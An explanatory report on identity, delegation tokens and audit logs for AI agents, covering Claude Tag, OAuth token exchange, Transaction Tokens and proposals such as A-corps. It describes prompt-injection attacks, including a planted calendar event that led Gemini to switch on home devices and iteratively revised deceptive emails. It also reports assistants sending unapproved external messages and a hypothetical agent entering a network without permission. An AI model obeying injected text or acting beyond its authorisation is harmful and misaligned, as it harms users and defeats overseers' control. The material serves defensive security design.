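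The accounts that Claude uses in other systems don't always follow these divisions. It posts in Slack as the Claude app, submits code as the Claude GitHub App, and uses a service account elsewhere. According to Anthropic's glossary, an administrator can apply one set of connections to many channels. If twenty channels use the same database account, their twenty agents appear in the database as one user. The account is still shared, even though it belongs to Claude and not to a person.

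The separation also depends on which account the administrator connects. Anthropic warns administrators to connect a dedicated account and never their personal login, because a personal login would let everyone in the channel use whatever that login can access.

### Keeping the credential away from the model

Claude works on each thread in a sandbox that doesn't contain the company's stored credentials. Suppose Jordan asks for a chart of last week's signups, which are in a company database. Claude's request to the database leaves the sandbox without a credential. A checkpoint called Agent Proxy, which Anthropic runs at the edge of the sandbox, compares the request's destination with the administrator's rules. If a rule matches, the proxy fetches the right credential from a separate store, attaches it and forwards the request. It blocks requests to destinations that haven't been allowed.

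An attacker who plants instructions in a document can't make Claude reveal a key it never received. The attacker might still persuade Claude to send a harmful request to a permitted system, and the proxy would attach the credential as usual. Administrators can reduce this risk by limiting a credential to one part of a service or to read-only requests, according to Anthropic's security documentation.

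A new installation can now reach a published list of software download sites by default, whereas the original post said that Claude could reach only destinations an administrator had allowed. Web searches run on Anthropic's servers, so the proxy's rules don't apply to them.

The credentials in the store may still be long-lived keys. As an alternative, Anthropic now offers to sign an identity token that lasts ten minutes and names the customer's organisation, the agent and the destination. The receiving system should check the token's signature, issuer, destination, expiry time and subject (the organisation and agent). The subject check is essential because all customers' tokens come from the same issuer, so another company's Claude could pass the other four checks.

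The receiving system relies on Anthropic to identify the agent correctly, whereas a company that runs SPIRE checks the program itself. The ten-minute limit fits the OpenID group's advice on short lifetimes. The group also wants companies to be able to cancel a token immediately, but nobody can cancel these tokens. When an administrator removes a connection to the company's own gateway, Claude stops using it at once, but a token already issued remains valid until its ten minutes end. According to Anthropic's reference page, the token can include the Slack channel but contains nothing about the person who made the request.

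### What Claude Tag records

The original post said that Claude Tag records every network call made with the agent's credentials, but Anthropic's current auditing guide describes the exported list of network events as "best effort", so a missing entry doesn't prove that Claude made no request. No log lists every action alongside the person who asked for it.

To trace a database query, an administrator would start with the database's log, which shows that Claude's service account ran it. On the Enterprise plan, the administrator can then use a separate interface to read the session's transcript, which contains the requests, Claude's replies and its tool calls. Code changes are easier to trace because each one links to the Slack thread where it began.

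When Claude posts in another channel, its message carries a line such as "on behalf of @jordan". According to Anthropic, this line names whoever last addressed Claude in the original thread. In the launch example, that might be Sam, even though Jordan started the task.

### Direct messages and personal connectors

Claude Tag still uses people's own accounts for some work. The current rules depend on where the request comes from:

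| Request | Access that Claude uses | Name on the work |
|---|---|---|
| In a channel or group message | Accounts that an administrator set up | Claude |
| From a scheduled task in a channel | The same accounts | Claude |
| In a channel or group message, with the requester's own tools | The requester's accounts, after approval | The requester |
| In a one-to-one message from someone with a connected Claude account | That person's accounts | That person, except that code submissions name the Claude GitHub App |

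In a one-to-one message, only one person gives instructions, so it is clear whose permissions the agent should use. Anthropic recommends these messages for drafting emails and for working with software that only one employee is licensed to use.

The third row is newer. The original post said a shared channel could never become a "side door into someone's private documents", because Claude used no personal credentials there. That changed in September 2026, according to a page on a personal blog called *Claude Tag*. In an example from Anthropic's current documentation, someone asks in a channel for a free half hour in their calendar. Claude shows that person a private prompt and uses their calendar connection only if they agree. They can choose to see every result before Claude posts it.

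Scheduled tasks and other people's requests in the thread can't use the connection. If the person chooses not to review everything, an automatic check holds back results that look sensitive, but Anthropic calls it "a screen, not a guarantee". An organisation can restrict individual connections but can't turn the feature off for channels as a whole.

Anthropic's exception makes sense because if Alice gave Claude's service account access to her calendar, everyone in the channel could ask about her appointments. With a personal connector, only Alice can ask, but Claude's work is recorded under her name, much as if she had lent it her account.

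## The case for credentials that name both the agent and the user

Whether the agent uses Alice's account or its own, the storage service's log names only the owner of that account. With delegation, the credential names both Alice and the agent, so the service can record that "backup-checker" read a file for Alice, and can refuse the request if either of them shouldn't have access.

South argues that delegation should replace impersonation. A company can get part of the benefit by giving the agent its own account and keeping a separate record of who gave it each task, such as the transcripts in Claude Tag. But a database that receives only the agent's name can't allow or refuse a query based on who requested it.

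### Exchanging two tokens for one

The main standard for this is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, from the IETF (the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards). It relies on an authorization server, the system that issues tokens. In the backup example, the exchange could go like this:

1. Alice signs in and asks the agent why the backup failed. The program around the model now has a token that identifies Alice.
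2. The program also has a token that identifies the agent as "backup-checker". It might have obtained this through workload checks like SPIFFE's.
3. The program sends both tokens to the authorization server, with Alice's as the "subject token" and the agent's as the "actor token". It also states which service it wants to use and which permissions it needs there.
4. The server checks that both tokens are valid and that this agent may act for Alice. Her token can include a field called "may_act", which names someone who may act for her.
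5. If the server approves, it issues a new token with Alice as the subject and the agent as the actor.
6. The program attaches the new token to its request to the storage service.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "alice@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "backup-checker" },
  "aud": "https://storage.company.example",
  "scope": "backup-logs:read",
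  "exp": 1796465100
}
```

The "iss" field identifies the authorization server that issued the token. The other fields each let the storage service check something different:

| Field | Value here | What the storage service can check |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("sub") | Alice | Whether Alice has access to the file |
| Actor ("act") | backup-checker | Whether this agent may use the service |
| Audience ("aud") | The storage service | Whether the token is for this service and not, say, the payroll system |
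| Scope ("scope") | Read the backup logs | Whether the token covers this operation (it would not cover deleting a file) |
| Expiry ("exp") | 10:05 UTC on 5 December 2026, in the form of a count of seconds since 1970 | Whether the token is still valid |

Authorization servers typically sign such tokens. The storage service should check the signature before relying on any field, because anyone can write a token with Alice's name in it.

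A correctly signed token doesn't prove that "backup-checker" sent the request. Unless the company also uses the proof-of-possession method that NIST recommends, a thief who copies the token before 10:05 can use it, and the agent's name will still appear in the log.

OAuth tokens can also contain a client ID, but this identifies an app's registration and may not identify the agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) distinguishes the client ID from the subject, who gave the authority, and the actor, who is using it. If a company registers one agent platform and runs forty different agents on it, all forty could have the same client ID.

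The actor field has a similar limit, since "backup-checker" may be running as forty copies. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Heather Flanagan, who writes about identity standards, describes a discussion of this problem at an IETF meeting in November. She says people who work on OAuth have not always been precise about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. The token exchange standard allows extra identifying details in the actor field, so a company could add a session number there, but the standard doesn't require one.

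### How an impersonation token differs

Without the "act" line, the sample token would be an impersonation token. The storage service would see only Alice.

The IETF standard supports both kinds of token. If the agent's program sends only Alice's token, the server can't issue a delegation token, because it has no actor to name. If the program sends both tokens, the server may still leave the agent out, since the standard lets each organisation decide when to include it. A vendor's claim to support token exchange therefore doesn't establish that its logs will name the agent.

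An impersonation token can have the same narrow scope and five-minute limit as a delegation token, so the storage service would refuse to delete a file in either case. But with an impersonation token, the service can't apply a lower download limit to agents alone or block one faulty agent. The authorization server may have recorded that it issued the token to an agent, but an investigator would need that server's records to find out, and the storage service can't access them when it decides whether to allow the request.

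### A chain of two agents

Suppose the backup logs don't explain the failure, and "backup-checker" asks another agent, "query-runner", to look in a database of past jobs. "Backup-checker" gets a token for calling "query-runner", with Alice as the subject and itself as the actor. "Query-runner" then sends that token and its own to the authorization server, and receives a new one for the database:

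```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "alice@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "query-runner",
    "act": { "sub": "backup-checker" }
  },
  "aud": "https://jobs-db.company.example",
  "scope": "job-history:read",
  "exp": 1796464980
}
```

The outer actor is the agent making the request now, and the one nested inside it acted earlier. If "query-runner" called another agent, the next token would have a new outer layer for that agent, and "backup-checker" would still be the innermost. The database can record the whole chain from this one token.

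The nested entries identify the earlier agents but don't include their permissions or the expiry times of their tokens. The database's log would therefore show that "backup-checker" came before "query-runner", but not what "backup-checker" had permission to do or what it asked for.

The standard also forbids the database from using the nested names to decide on access. The database may consider only the current actor and the token's main fields, such as the subject and scope. Suppose the company learns that an attacker has taken over "backup-checker". A database that follows the standard can't reject a request on the grounds that this name appears further down the chain. The company has to block such requests before they reach the database, by having the authorization server refuse new tokens to "backup-checker" and having "query-runner" reject calls from it.

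### Reducing permissions at each step

Alice might be able to read and edit five databases. "Backup-checker" needs only to read the backup logs and the job history, and "query-runner" needs only the job history. If each new token covers less than the one before, an attacker who tricks "query-runner" can read only the job history.

The OpenID Foundation group recommends reducing permissions so that no agent in a chain has more authority than whoever called it. The group worries that permissions will otherwise build up. For example, if one agent can read email and another can use the finance system, an agent that can impersonate both has access to both systems.

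With token exchange, the authorization server can issue a narrower token at each step, but someone has to write the rules for doing so. South lists the lack of a clear mechanism for this as an unsolved problem when agents create or instruct other agents.

An agent can also easily request too much access by accident. Under the IETF standard, a request for several permissions at several services covers every combination. If "backup-checker" wants to read from the log store and delete from the job database, but lists both permissions and both services in one request, it is asking to read and delete at both. Making a separate request for each service avoids this.

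Reducing permissions at each step can require the agent at the start of the chain to hold permissions it never uses itself. If "query-runner" also has to open a support ticket for Alice, "backup-checker" must have permission to open tickets, because it can't pass on a permission it doesn't have. An agent that coordinates ten others could therefore need nearly all of their permissions, which would make it the most valuable one to attack. The company could instead let "query-runner" open tickets with its own permissions, but then anyone who can instruct "query-runner" can open tickets through it.

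### When a service drops the earlier names

The chain is complete only if every service preserves it. If "query-runner" logs in to the database with its own credential, neither Alice nor "backup-checker" appears in the database's log. The OpenID Foundation group describes the same problem in a four-step chain, where the request that reaches the last service may identify only "Agent D".

If "query-runner" exchanges the incoming token without adding its own, the server has no basis for naming it as the new actor, and the database might receive a token that names only Alice. A server could also record the current actor but omit the earlier actor. The database would still have the names it needs to decide on access, but someone investigating a strange query would not know that the instruction came from another agent.

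The token exchange standard has had nested actors since 2020, so the OpenID group's statement that existing token formats don't cleanly represent a chain like this seems too strong for that standard. McGuinness describes the problem more precisely as the lack of a consistent way to use the actor field across different kinds of token, which leaves organisations to rely on their own conventions. One company's token may contain the full chain in a form that another company's software doesn't recognise. McGuinness proposes common rules and a label for the type of actor, which would distinguish AI agents from other software in a database. The proposal is an individual's draft, and its April 2026 version was due to expire in October.

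### Delegation between companies

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF. If a working group adopts it, the group revises it and sends it to the IETF's steering group, which must approve it before it becomes a standard. Several additions to token exchange are at different stages of this process.

Token exchange is simplest when one authorization server handles every step. If Alice's agent needs a document from another company's service, that service has its own authorization server, which has no particular reason to trust a token from Alice's employer. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, deal with a common version of this problem, in which employees already sign in to both applications through the same company login system, known as an identity provider. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is the format of the sample tokens above.)

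Under the proposal, the agent's application sends the identity provider proof that Alice has signed in. The identity provider then issues a signed grant addressed to the other company's authorization server. The grant identifies Alice and includes a client ID for the application that will act for her. The authorization server decides under its own rules whether to accept the grant and which permissions to allow. If it accepts the grant, it issues the access token.

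In the ordinary OAuth procedure, Alice would approve the connection on a screen, and the identity provider would not see that the two applications had connected. The new grant lets her employer see and control these connections without Alice having to approve each one. That could help with a problem South predicts, where people face thousands of requests from agents and approve them by reflex. But the token is weaker evidence of what Alice wanted. It shows that her company's policy allowed the agent to act for her, but she may not have known about this particular connection.

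The May 2026 version is a working-group draft. It builds on a more general draft for passing identity between organisations. By June 2026 the steering group had approved the general draft, which was waiting for publication, according to *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026).

### Transaction Tokens inside one organisation

A request to a large company's systems may pass through a dozen internal programs. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a way to give each program a record of who started the request and what it was for. The program that receives the request from outside exchanges the incoming token for a short-lived internal one, which the later programs then use.

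In one example, a customer orders 100 Microsoft shares. The internal token contains a code for the customer, a unique transaction number, the name of the program that requested the token, and the details of the order. The token expires after six minutes. Its signature covers all of this, so if a program in the middle changes 100 shares to 1,000, the next program can detect the change. Investigators can also search every program's log for the transaction number.

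Transaction tokens mainly add order details to ordinary token exchange. A normal token might give an agent permission to trade shares, while a transaction token can show that this request was for 100 shares of one company. But in the basic procedure, every program uses the same token, so its permissions don't narrow and it doesn't gain a new name at each step.

A transaction token identifies a user or program as its subject but has no standard field for an AI agent acting on that user's behalf. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes two more fields, one for the agent and one for the person or system that set it to work. The proposal is an individual draft by an Amazon employee, and its April version was due to expire in October. The main Transaction Tokens draft is much closer to becoming a standard. By August 2026 the OAuth working group had reached consensus on it and aimed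 to send it to the steering group in December.

### WIMSE and the AUDIT session

Delegation also depends on a reliable way to identify the agent. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) is writing standards for the credentials that programs use to identify themselves. These credentials could supply the actor token in an exchange. The group's draft on workload credentials ties a program's identity to a key, using either a certificate or a JWT. According to notes from the group's July 2026 meeting, the draft was in final review within the group, with hopes of finishing before the November meeting. Like SPIFFE certificates, these credentials only authenticate the program.

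*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the group is also working on an AI Identity Management System (AIMS). Many proposals for authorizing agents have appeared, including two independent ones that are both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other is contributing to work at the OpenID Foundation.

None of these tokens would give an investigator a complete account of a task that crosses several organisations. To make such an account possible, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session on common formats for linking what a user intended, who delegated to whom, how permissions changed and what the agents did. Existing logs and authorization systems each capture part of this, but they have no common way to connect the parts.

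The IETF declined the request in July 2026 but held a session on AUDIT at IETF 127, its meeting in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. It was a "birds of a feather" session, meant to discuss whether and how to start new work. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the project's scope and draft charter. In late 2026 AUDIT was still a proposal for a working group, unlike token exchange, which was already a finished standard.

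Kieran Sweeney, an engineer, asked the project for guidance on chains in which some steps don't use OAuth. If "query-runner" reaches an old database with an API key, the database may have nowhere to record Alice's name or the name of the agent that called. A company with many older systems could adopt every standard above and still lose the record of the user and agent at the last step.

### The privacy cost of naming the user

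A credential that names both the agent and the user gives the user's name to every service that receives it. This may be what everyone wants inside one company, but it is less welcome when a person sends an agent to shops, clinics and employers' websites.

Flanagan gives the example of someone who wants a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Records of the agent's task could reveal the condition, the budget and the interview, whereas a browsing history might show visits to some airline websites. If several services receive the same identifier for the user, they could also combine their data about that person.

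She argues that a service can confirm that an agent has permission to act without knowing who gave that permission. The IETF standard permits this. It advises organisations to put only the necessary data in a token, and it allows the user to be anonymous or pseudonymous. An airline could receive a code in the subject field that means nothing to other companies, while the service that issued the token keeps the record linking that code to the real person. Investigators could still trace a fraudulent booking with that service's help. The airline could not trace it alone, so this version of delegation loses some of the convenience of having both names in one log.

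### Agents that run when no user is present

Delegation is hardest to apply when the user is absent. Suppose Alice scheduled "backup-checker" in March to run at two every morning. Token exchange requires a subject token, but Alice is asleep when the agent needs one. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the OAuth working group held a series of meetings in September to examine whether its old assumptions still hold, partly because software agents now act with less direct human involvement.

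The company could store a refresh token, a credential that a program uses to get new access tokens after the old ones expire. Under the IETF standard, servers typically don't issue one after a token exchange, but they can when the user is absent. Each night's token can then name both Alice and the agent, as it would if she were at her desk. But the company now has to protect a long-lived secret, which short-lived tokens were supposed to avoid. Alice's approval in March also has to cover whatever the agent decides to do in November.

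Ending such an arrangement also takes some care. An exchange doesn't create a lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling Alice's original token doesn't necessarily cancel those the server has already issued from it. This hardly matters if the new tokens last five minutes, but if they last a week, the agent could go on acting for Alice for days after she leaves the company.

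A program could also request a token in Alice's name without having any credential from her. The Transaction Tokens draft allows an internal program to start a job on a timer and choose a user based on information it already has. The program can support its request with a token it signed itself, or even with unsigned data. The token service checks the program's identity and decides whether to allow the request. Tulshibagwale and colleagues call this impersonation. The resulting token names Alice in the same subject field as a token from a request she made herself. It also names the program that requested it, which is a useful clue for an investigator, but Alice's name in the token doesn't prove that she asked for anything.

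The simplest option is for the agent to act under its own name only. This probably gives the most accurate record of the nightly backup check. The backups belong to the company, nobody asked for this particular run, and the job should continue if Alice leaves. The company can separately record that she set up the schedule.

Giving an agent permanent access under its own name works less well for a job that reads Alice's mailbox every morning and drafts replies. The agent needs access because it is working for her, and this arrangement could let other people who use the agent read her email. A stored refresh token that covers only her mailbox seems a better choice, if Alice can cancel it and has to renew her approval periodically.

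Some jobs have no obvious user to name. If a customer's email triggers an agent that issues refunds, the customer started the task but has no authority over the company's payment system to delegate. An employee may have that authority but not know the email has arrived. When a job belongs to a whole team, several people could be named, but the credential has only one subject field.

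## The view that identity does not settle the main problem

Suppose Alice's company adopts delegation, and its storage service receives a valid token that names both Alice and "backup-checker". The token shows which agent is calling and for whom, but sceptics argue that it may not show whether the service should do what the agent asks. Some also doubt that "backup-checker" is one stable thing that an account can identify, and others object that agents' identities expose too much about the people who use them.

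### Permission for a particular action

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* describes a customer support agent that emails a summary to someone outside the company. When the agent starts, it gets a short-lived credential through checks like SPIFFE's. The model then writes the email and chooses the recipient. The credential proves that the support agent is asking to send the email, but not that the recipient should receive the summary. Nobody could have approved the email in advance, because it didn't exist until the model wrote it.

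Giving an agent access to a service also does not settle what it may do there. A company can let an agent use its payments system without having decided which payments the agent may make. The paper therefore argues that rules for agents usually have to depend on the details of an action, such as the recipient of an email, the amount of a payment or the type of record. It describes a proven identity without such rules as just "a label".

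Ordinary OAuth permissions rarely go into this much detail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "email.send", a permission that doesn't specify a recipient or a task. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add the details of a particular transaction, but someone still has to work out those details from what the user said. If Alice tells an agent to "summarize and send the report", she has given it a goal but no recipients, so the agent has to guess them.

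The best reply is that a system can't apply different rules to different agents unless it can tell them apart. Suppose the support agent should email only customers and the finance agent should email only the auditors. If the mail system can't distinguish the two agents, it has to let both of them email both groups. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) makes this point about teams of coding agents. A single policy for the whole task can remove permissions that the task doesn't need, but it can't give two agents different permissions. An agent that only reads the project's files would keep the permission to run commands, because the agent that tests the code needs it.

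The more varied a company's rules are, the more this reply matters. A limit of $500 per payment works on Alice's own account too, but it then applies to Alice as well as her agent. A company that wants stricter rules for agents than for people, or different rules for different agents, needs a way to distinguish them. Separate identities are much less useful to a company that applies the same limits to everybody. In either case, writing the rules is most of the work.

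### Instructions from the wrong person

An agent with a valid identity may still be serving an attacker, as in the confused deputy problem. A model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish which parts come from someone with authority over it. usize (2026) concedes this in *Why There's No Such Thing as an AI Co-Worker*, after a year of arguing that agents need their own identities. In one example, Bob tells a shared Slack agent to mention cupcakes in all its future answers, and Alice then asks it to get serious and summarise some technical issues. Whether the summary should mention cupcakes depends on which of them has more authority, which the model can't reliably determine. Putting names in front of messages helps, but it stops working when one user quotes another.

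Giving the agent its own account doesn't solve this. The storage service can then identify the agent, but the account doesn't help the agent work out who wrote the text it is reading.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email that asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The agent doesn't know whether the approval is real, but if it ignores every such statement, it will also ignore genuine approvals.

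They prove this by comparing two situations, one in which the head of department approved the refund and one in which an attacker made up the approval. If the agent has the same information in both, it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in both. The attack then succeeds with probability *p*, and the genuine request fails with probability 1 − *p*. Reducing the attacker's chance of success from 50% to 10% therefore raises the chance of refusing a genuine refund from 50% to 90%.

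The proof applies only when the agent can't check the claim. If the company's approval system signs each approval, the agent's software can verify the signature and tell the two situations apart. Identity is then useful again, but mainly that of the person giving the approval. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that such checks help, but point out that each covers only some claims and that attackers can keep inventing new ones.

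Another test used email assistants whose users had not authorised them to send anything. A separate model wrote deceptive emails and revised them after each failure. It eventually got an assistant to send a message in nearly all of 150 scenarios, whereas unrevised emails succeeded less than 1% of the time. Many of the successful emails contained a fake message from the assistant's own user.

Knowing who sent a request isn't always enough either. In a test with no attacker, a colleague's email contained two requests. The assistant had permission for the first, an internal task, but nobody had approved the second, a message to someone outside the company. Three models available in spring 2026 sent the outside message in 6%, 34% and 65% of cases. The email really came from the colleague, so a better login would not have prevented these messages. But when the user stated that outside messages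 needed their approval, two of the models stopped sending them, and the third still did so in 12% of cases.

usize proposes giving the model the authenticated identity of whoever wrote each piece of text, through a separate channel that the text itself can't alter. Researchers have tried this with three fixed categories (system, user and data), but according to usize nobody has connected it to a real login system. Even a model that never followed outside instructions could still put an attacker's false information into an action, such as a wrong account number in a payment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives this type of attack as a reason why separating instructions from data, itself an unsolved research problem, probably wouldn't be enough.

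It therefore seems unwise to let the model decide who has authority. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) examines models that come to treat a user as their developer because the user claimed to be. It warns against letting applications use such a belief as a login or a permission. *aiAuthZ* (2026) recommends making authorization decisions in a separate system, because an attacker who can influence the model may also be able to influence checks that run inside the agent's own program. An agent identity can give that system a trustworthy way to determine which agent is making a request. It won't stop an attacker from deceiving the agent, but it can help limit what the deceived agent can do.

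### What counts as the same agent

Suppose a company gave an agent called "backup-checker" an account in March. The company has since moved the agent to a new model, rewritten its instructions and given it a tool for deleting old backups, but the account name is the same. An administrator who approved the agent in March, when it could only read logs, might not approve it now.

Some of these changes are easy to miss. *Five Primitives* points out that editing a tool's description can change an agent's behaviour without changing any code, because the model reads the description when it decides what to do. If an attacker replaces one of the agent's components, the log can become "an accurate account of a compromised thing behaving legitimately".

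Agents can also split and combine in ways that employees can't. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imagined case in 2030 in which someone asks Claude to improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies and a network-mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of these programs used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify which one approved the connection to that network.

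Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why it is hard to say how many agents took part:

- Several copies may work together as a swarm.
- Models from different companies may cooperate closely on one task.
- An agent's parts may change one at a time until none of the originals remain.
- Some agents exist for minutes and others for years.
- A copy may include only the model, or also its instructions and the conversation so far.
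- Outsiders can't see an agent's goals directly, and two agents can behave alike for different reasons.

A lasting account can still be useful if the company reviews it after important changes. Surapani and colleagues recommend a new approval when an agent gains a tool or starts handing work to another agent, and list a change of model or instructions among the reasons to cancel its existing permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls for organisations to repeat their checks when an agent or its model changes. If the company keeps a dated list of changes, including any that the model's provider announces, an investigator could work out which version of "backup-checker" ran on a given night.

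### A new identity for each task

A more radical answer is to stop giving agents lasting identities. Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral* proposes giving an agent a new identity each time it starts a task. A central program checks the agent's software, where it runs and whom it is working for. It then issues a credential for that task only, which expires when the task ends, so the agent can't carry its permissions over to the next one. In the post's sample rule, the identity contains Alice's name and a session number, lasts thirty minutes and allows the agent to sign documents and read a calendar.

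*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) also recommends tying credentials to a single task or session, which suits short-lived agents. Otsuka and colleagues note that some agents run for less time than an ordinary login session.

Unmitigated Risk's main example is an attack on Google's Gemini assistant. Researchers at Tel Aviv University hid instructions in a calendar event, and Gemini stored them in its memory when a user asked about their schedule. When the user said "thanks" in an unrelated conversation days later, Gemini followed the instructions and switched on devices in the user's home.

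A new identity for the second conversation would not have been enough to stop this, because an agent with a new credential but the same memory still has the attacker's instructions. The credential would have helped if it had not given access to the home devices, but the company running the agent would also have had to separate or clear the agent's memory between tasks.

Issuing so many identities also has a drawback. Mark Novak, commenting on the post, points out that the service that checks agents would have to be extremely reliable, since no agent could start work without it. He suggests "six-nines" reliability, or 99.9999%, which allows about 32 seconds of downtime a year.

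Finding out whether an agent has been getting worse also requires an identity that lasts longer than one task. So does blocking the agent, because cancelling last night's identity won't stop it from getting a new one tonight. *SoulAuth* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Unmitigated Risk and proposes lasting identities for long-lived agents. It treats an agent as distinct from any one running copy, so the agent keeps its identity when a copy ends.

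Companies can combine these approaches, because a name can last longer than the credential that proves it. This keeps most of the safety benefit of giving each task its own identity without losing the agent's history. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a procurement agent with a lasting name and a credential that is valid for minutes. A separate delegation token specifies the person the agent is working for, its task, the tools it can use, its budget and when its authority ends. Surapani and colleagues also favour this combination, though they accept that other designs may suit some organisations better.

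### Keys and an accountable owner

Arbel and colleagues argue that the law can assign responsibility without first defining what counts as one agent. They distinguish "thin" identity, which connects an AI system's action to a responsible person, from "thick" identity, which separates AI agents from one another according to their goals. Establishing thin identity mainly requires knowing whose authority the agent used.

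They propose a new type of company, the "A-corp", run by AI agents and owned by identifiable people. A public register would list each A-corp's owners and the public keys for checking its signatures. In the internet example, the first copy of Claude would hold the A-corp's main private key and could issue limited tokens to the others. One copy's token might let it inspect the network settings, and another's might let it spend up to $100. A bank could check the second token and its spending limit without working out whether the two copies are the same agent. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the tokens back to the main key and the owner.

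An A-corp would be legally responsible for everything done with its keys, even if one of its agents had exceeded its role. This gives its owner a reason to protect the keys. It also means that after a theft, the records would lead to the key's owner, not the thief. Owners would normally risk only the money they had put into the company, although Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold them liable for more if, for example, the company had too little money for the risks it took.

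Proponents of A-corps don't think thin identity is enough, because owners can't watch everything their agents do. They want the law to influence the agents directly by taking an A-corp's money when it causes harm. Because agents need money and computing power to pursue their goals, proponents expect them to avoid such losses and share control only with agents whose goals match their own. Over time, each A-corp would behave like one coherent agent. This is a prediction, since no A-corps exist yet. The argument for keys and registered owners doesn't depend on it, but it does depend on governments creating the register and requiring its use.

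An owner's name answers a lawyer's question better than an engineer's. If "backup-checker" deletes a file, the company already knows that it owns the agent. Its engineers need to find the version and the session, which calls for more than one kind of identifier:

| What to identify | Example | Main use | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent over time | "backup-checker" | Reviewing its history or blocking it | Changes to its model, instructions or tools |
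| Its current version | The model, instructions and tools in use since October | Finding out when its behaviour changed | Which running copy acted |
| The task or session | The run at 2 a.m. on 5 December | Tracing one action or ending one copy's access | Patterns across many tasks |
| The owner | Alice's company | Deciding who has to answer for harm | Which agent to repair |

### Identifying the people behind agents

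The privacy objection is weakest inside one organisation. Alice's employer already knows who she is, and its investigators want to link her agent's actions across the company's systems. She still loses some privacy, because her requests to an agent might reveal why she opened the parental leave policy. The company can reduce this loss by limiting who can read such requests and how long it keeps them.

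The objection is stronger on the open internet, where a clinic, a recruiter and a housing website could combine their records on Alice if her agent gave all three the same identifier. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025), which is about identifiers in general, adds that a single service can use a permanent identifier to connect someone's visits over time.

Flanagan questions whether services need to identify agents at all. Services may want to do so to decide who is liable for a mistake, to block malicious requests, or for commercial reasons. For example, some companies could lose income if agents compare prices and buy products without their users seeing advertisements. These purposes require different information, and some don't require an identity. A website has little need to know whose agent is reading a public timetable.

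China's national identity system for agents shows how far separating the agent's name from the user's can help. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), each agent has the same public identifier across every service, so companies that pool their records can build a profile of the agent. They can't use the identity system to find its user, because the system keeps the link between agent and user separate from businesses' records.

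Separating the records keeps the businesses from using the identity system to identify Alice, but they may still be able to infer who she is. A profile with a clinic in a small town, a job application and a flight might fit only one person. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) studies whether AI agents can identify people from anonymised traces like these, a risk that earlier privacy tests of agents didn't measure directly. Separating the records also doesn't protect Alice from anyone who can legitimately look up the link.

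Arbel and colleagues defend identification by comparing it to a credit card. A shop checks that the card is valid, while the bank keeps the customer's details private unless legally forced to disclose them. An agent could similarly prove that it has a registered owner without naming the owner to the shop. This would protect owners' privacy well from shops, but less well from governments. In a country where officials can search the register freely, they could use it to follow much of what people do through their agents. One compromise would be to require registration for agents that act for businesses and public bodies, but not for people's personal agents.

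An agent could also use different identifiers at different services, or even on different visits. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* recommends making separate visits impossible to link unless someone deliberately allows it, and preventing the organisation that issues an identifier from seeing where people use it. Anonymous credentials, which let someone prove a fact without revealing who they are, can do this in theory but would disrupt the way many organisations work. They also make it harder for a shop to ban a badly behaved agent, since the shop may not recognise it the next day.

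None of this is a reason for Alice's agent to use her password. If it logs in to an airline's website as her, the airline gets her name and doesn't learn that an agent is involved. The privacy objection is strongest when she could have used a website without logging in, for instance to compare fares. If the airline required every agent to show a permanent identifier before seeing prices, Alice would lose some privacy by sending an agent instead of looking herself.

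## Can the logs show which agent acted and for whom?

After an incident, investigators can use other records besides the account name, and some of these identify the agent more precisely than the account name does. Supporters of separate identities often base their case on such investigations. The OpenID Foundation group argues that when an agent logs in with a person's credentials and does something harmful, investigators can't determine which of the two was responsible. If that is right, a company that shares or lends accounts can't attribute the actions taken through them.

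### A deleted table

Suppose Alice's company keeps its customer orders in a database, and one Monday morning the "orders" table is missing. According to the database log, the account "data-tools" ran DROP TABLE, the command that deletes a table, at 03:12:07 on Saturday. Twelve agents and three engineers, including Alice, use that account.

In fact, an agent called "table-cleaner" deleted the table while working for Alice. How much of this the log entry reveals depends on how the agent logged in:

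| Arrangement | Log entry | Who could have deleted the table |
|---|---|---|
| A shared account | `03:12:07 user=data-tools DROP TABLE orders` | Any of fifteen: twelve agents and three engineers |
| Alice's account | `03:12:07 user=alice DROP TABLE orders` | Alice, or any agent that uses her account |
| The agent's own account | `03:12:07 user=table-cleaner DROP TABLE orders` | One agent, but perhaps any of forty running copies |
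| A credential that names both | `03:12:07 user=alice actor=table-cleaner DROP TABLE orders` | The copies of that agent that were working for Alice, perhaps three |
| The same credential with a session identifier | `03:12:07 user=alice actor=table-cleaner session=7f3a DROP TABLE orders` | One copy |

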